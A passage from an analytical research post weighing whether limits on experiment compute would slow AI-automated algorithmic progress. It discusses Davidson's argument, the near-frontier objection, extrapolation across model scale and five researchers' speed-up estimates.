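Davidson builds on this possibility in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The sceptic Davidson describes accepts that AI researchers could probably use experiment compute somewhat better, but argues that experiments will eventually become as efficient as possible while new ideas keep getting harder to find. On this view, each advance will then take more experiments than the last, so progress will slow if compute stays fixed.

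Davidson answers that research depends on the number of experiments, which better algorithms raise without new chips. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same compute is enough for twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Some of those experiments may lead to the next improvement in efficiency.

Whether this makes progress accelerate depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose a company can afford 100 experiments a month and needs 1,200 to double its training efficiency, which takes a year. The doubled efficiency then lets it afford 200 a month. If the next doubling also needs 1,200 experiments, it takes six months. If it needs 2,400, it takes another year, and if it needs 3,600, it takes 18 months. So cheaper experiments always help, but progress accelerates only if the number needed grows more slowly than the number the company can afford.

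Records of past runs are another possible source of compounding, because every experiment adds data for predicting later ones. The forecasts that Zhao and colleagues tested improved more with a large database of past runs than with a small one. But old runs become less informative when researchers change the architecture or the data. Learning from earlier tasks doesn't always help even within standard benchmarks. In *Cost-Sensitive Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Transfer of Learning Curve Extrapolation* (2024), a new method that used earlier tasks clearly beat its rivals, but an older method adapted to use them performed like the other baselines on all but one benchmark. The perfect-foresight limit also caps how much compute better predictions can save.

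Savings continue despite that limit because new methods require new searches. A new optimizer or a new form of reinforcement learning has settings whose best values nobody knows yet. If each new method brings another 64 configurations, successive halving saves about 61 full runs every time. The total saved grows with each search, but the saving remains about 20-fold, since ten searches take 32.5 full runs instead of 640.

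### Do experiments have to be nearly as large as the final run?

The main objection to Davidson's argument is that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative enough. In Davidson's example, each experiment uses 1% of a lab's compute, so a lab with fixed compute can run only 100 at a time, no matter how efficient its algorithms become. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, explain that better algorithms improve experiments and the largest runs in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

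In the example of the company that needs 1,200 experiments for its first doubling of efficiency, this removes the benefit of cheaper experiments:

| Experiments needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Months for three successive doublings, if experiments get cheaper | Months if experiments must keep pace with the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 12, 6, 3 | 12, 12, 12 |
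| Twice as many | 12, 12, 12 | 12, 24, 48 |
| Three times as many | 12, 18, 27 | 12, 36, 108 |

A company could avoid the problem for a while by training models of the same capability with less and less compute, instead of building more capable ones. An experiment of a given size would then stay close in size to the company's largest run.

Davidson makes two replies to the objection. First, researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of the lab's compute. Second, over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If such experiments had been the bottleneck, Davidson argues, progress in algorithms would have slowed.

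The historical argument is weaker than it looks because it relies on the worldwide number of experiments, and a single company may have kept its own number constant. If the cost of a company's largest run grows from $1 million to $100 million and its budget for experiments grows from $500,000 to $50 million, it can still run 500 experiments, each costing a thousandth as much as the largest run.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured progress could come from scaling up a handful of innovations that save more compute in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation fits this. They account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain over the LSTM by 2023, and two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and the correction to the rule for allocating compute, make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. If that is right, progress could have looked steady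 because training compute kept growing, even if researchers were finding fewer new ideas.

Rank reversals would only slightly weaken Davidson's other reply, about extrapolation, if they all came from noise or poor tuning, which researchers can correct with small runs. Reversals caused by scale itself are harder to deal with. In Wang and Kanamori's experiments on repeating scarce text, copying the best repetition count from 80 million parameters to 520 million raised the loss by 0.854 nat on medical papers and 2.492 nat on court opinions, compared with the best of the few counts they tested.

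Following the trend across several small sizes worked much better. The resulting short lists also included the best of the seven original repetition counts at 200 million parameters. The single counts picked by a curve fitted to models of up to 80 million parameters had losses within 0.01 nat of the best tested at that size. Extrapolation can therefore correct some reversals, but over a larger jump in size, to 520 million parameters, a similar curve for mathematics and code chose 4 repetitions when 8 was better.

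The small models in these tests weren't very small either. For the same number of tokens, an 80-million-parameter run takes 15% as much compute as a 520-million-parameter one. Davidson's argument depends on researchers extrapolating from smaller and smaller fractions of the largest runs' compute as those runs improve. Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers can always learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size of the largest run, they can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. But this advantage is constant, so it doesn't determine whether progress accelerates. The savings compound only if the required fraction keeps shrinking.

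People close to large training runs report that small tests can mislead. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, described many changes that look good in small runs but not in large ones, according to Epoch AI. Small tests can also make a useful method look ineffective. A researcher interviewed by Forethought said that training on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a test on the older models could have led researchers to reject it. Josephson, who disputes Davidson's conclusion, still thinks mid-sized experiments are probably enough to find such ideas.

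Economic estimates don't settle whether the savings are bounded or compound. Whitfill and Wu's data from four AI companies suggest that labor can easily replace compute if all experiments count, but hardly at all if only near-frontier experiments do. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed and say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow with the largest runs.

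The two sides differ less in their forecasts than in their arguments. Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that automated research would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. The Epoch AI article predicts strong compute bottlenecks but still gives about a 15% chance of a similar amount of progress in a year.

### Five researchers' estimates

Forethought conducted its interviews in March 2024 with current and former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers first asked each researcher to recall a project of at least a month and estimate how long it would have taken with the 30 fast-thinking copies of every employee described earlier. They then asked how quickly the company would make 3, 10 or 30 years' worth of normal progress. Finally, they asked about particular improvements one by one. The figures for experiments refer to the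 time the experimental part of a project takes, while the last column gives the overall pace of AI progress:

| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments wherever possible | Overall pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% faster | 15% faster | 5% faster | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2 times | Less than from fixing bugs | More than from fixing bugs | 3.3 times |
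| 3 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times | 20 times |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "Massively" faster | 2.5 to 10 times |
| 5 | 5% faster | 10% to 15% faster | 15% to 20% faster | 3 to 10 times |

Forethought summarizes the last column as 2 to 20 times, although Researcher 1 expected a factor of only 1.5, or three years of progress in two years. These figures cover everything the copies could do, including writing code, having ideas and producing data, so they aren't estimates of the gain from better experiment selection.

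The researchers disagreed sharply about experimental design. Two expected experiments to finish 10% to 15% faster, and two expected them to finish at least twice as fast. One said that near-optimal design "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". Another, arguing for a larger speedup, suggested that AI systems could read the entire research literature, which no person can do, and exchange ideas quickly across the research community.

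Another researcher thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than the rest. The researcher also thought the AI copies might find more of the valuable ones. If the best of 100 experiments is worth 1, the second best 1/2, the third best 1/3 and so on, the top ten hold 56% of the total value. Running only those ten would yield 5.6 times as much value per experiment as running all 100. If all the experiments were equally valuable, choosing among them would gain nothing. The disagreement about design may therefore be partly about how unequal experiments are, which companies could check against their own records.

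Researcher 3's answers also show that multiplying separate savings is misleading. Besides the figures in the table, they expected better use of people and chips to speed up whole projects 10 to 100 times. Multiplying all four estimates gives a factor of 400 to 20,000, but they expected overall progress to be only 20 times as fast. Some of the savings presumably overlap, and other parts of the work would still take time.

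The five researchers were all contacts of the interviewers, who consider them most representative of people who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviewers also read out the list of possible improvements, which may have influenced the answers. The interviews took place before AI agents wrote most of the code at leading companies, so the researchers had little experience of anything like the scenario. In the scenario, compute also kept growing at its usual rate, so the estimates don't show what would happen if it stayed fixed.

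### One-time, repeated and self-reinforcing gains

Whether savings compound depends partly on what happens after the first gain. A one-time gain, such as switching from exhaustive testing to successive halving, raises the amount researchers learn per unit of compute to a new level, where it stays. A developer could check for this by comparing the old and new methods on fresh problems each year. If the gain was one-time, the new method would keep its advantage, but the savings factor wouldn't grow.

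With a repeated gain, the savings factor over the same old method keeps rising because people keep finding improvements. Measuring it requires comparing each year's best method with the old one at a fixed amount of compute, since a one-time change can otherwise look like a repeated one. Suppose a new network design's savings factor grows in proportion to compute^0.2. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1 times a year. At that rate, the design's measured efficiency would rise by 33% a year (4.1^0.2 ≈ 1.33) without any new ideas. They also point out that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline, and can look exponential against one old method and zero against another.

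Frontier models' savings factor over human experts on TasteVal has been rising, which is the closest thing to evidence of repeated gains in experiment selection. But developers trained each new model with more compute and data than the last, so the trend doesn't show that one improvement in experiment selection led to the next.

A gain is self-reinforcing if each improvement makes the next arrive sooner even though compute and staff stay the same. Chan and colleagues give an example in which AI systems do all the research. With average estimates of how much research effort each advance takes, every doubling of software efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months. But the calculation leaves out limits on compute and data, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop the acceleration.

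A faster overall pace doesn't by itself show that gains are self-reinforcing, because labor and compute have also grown. To separate these effects, a company could randomly give some research teams its current methods for choosing experiments and others last year's methods, with equal compute. It could then measure how long each team takes to improve those methods by another 10%. If teams with the current methods finish no sooner, earlier gains aren't speeding up later ones.

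Such trials would have to use realistic problems. METR warns that agents may do well on textbook-style tasks without being able to improve highly optimized algorithms at the frontier. It adds that AI's effect on researchers' productivity is very difficult to measure by experiment. Chan and colleagues also want companies to disclose how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers.

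Companies could test the near-frontier objection directly by recording how much compute the smallest pilot runs need to reliably pick the same winners as full-scale runs. If that compute falls year after year as a share of the full run, Davidson's argument becomes stronger. If the share stays at, say, 1%, small pilots are still worth running, but their advantage doesn't grow.
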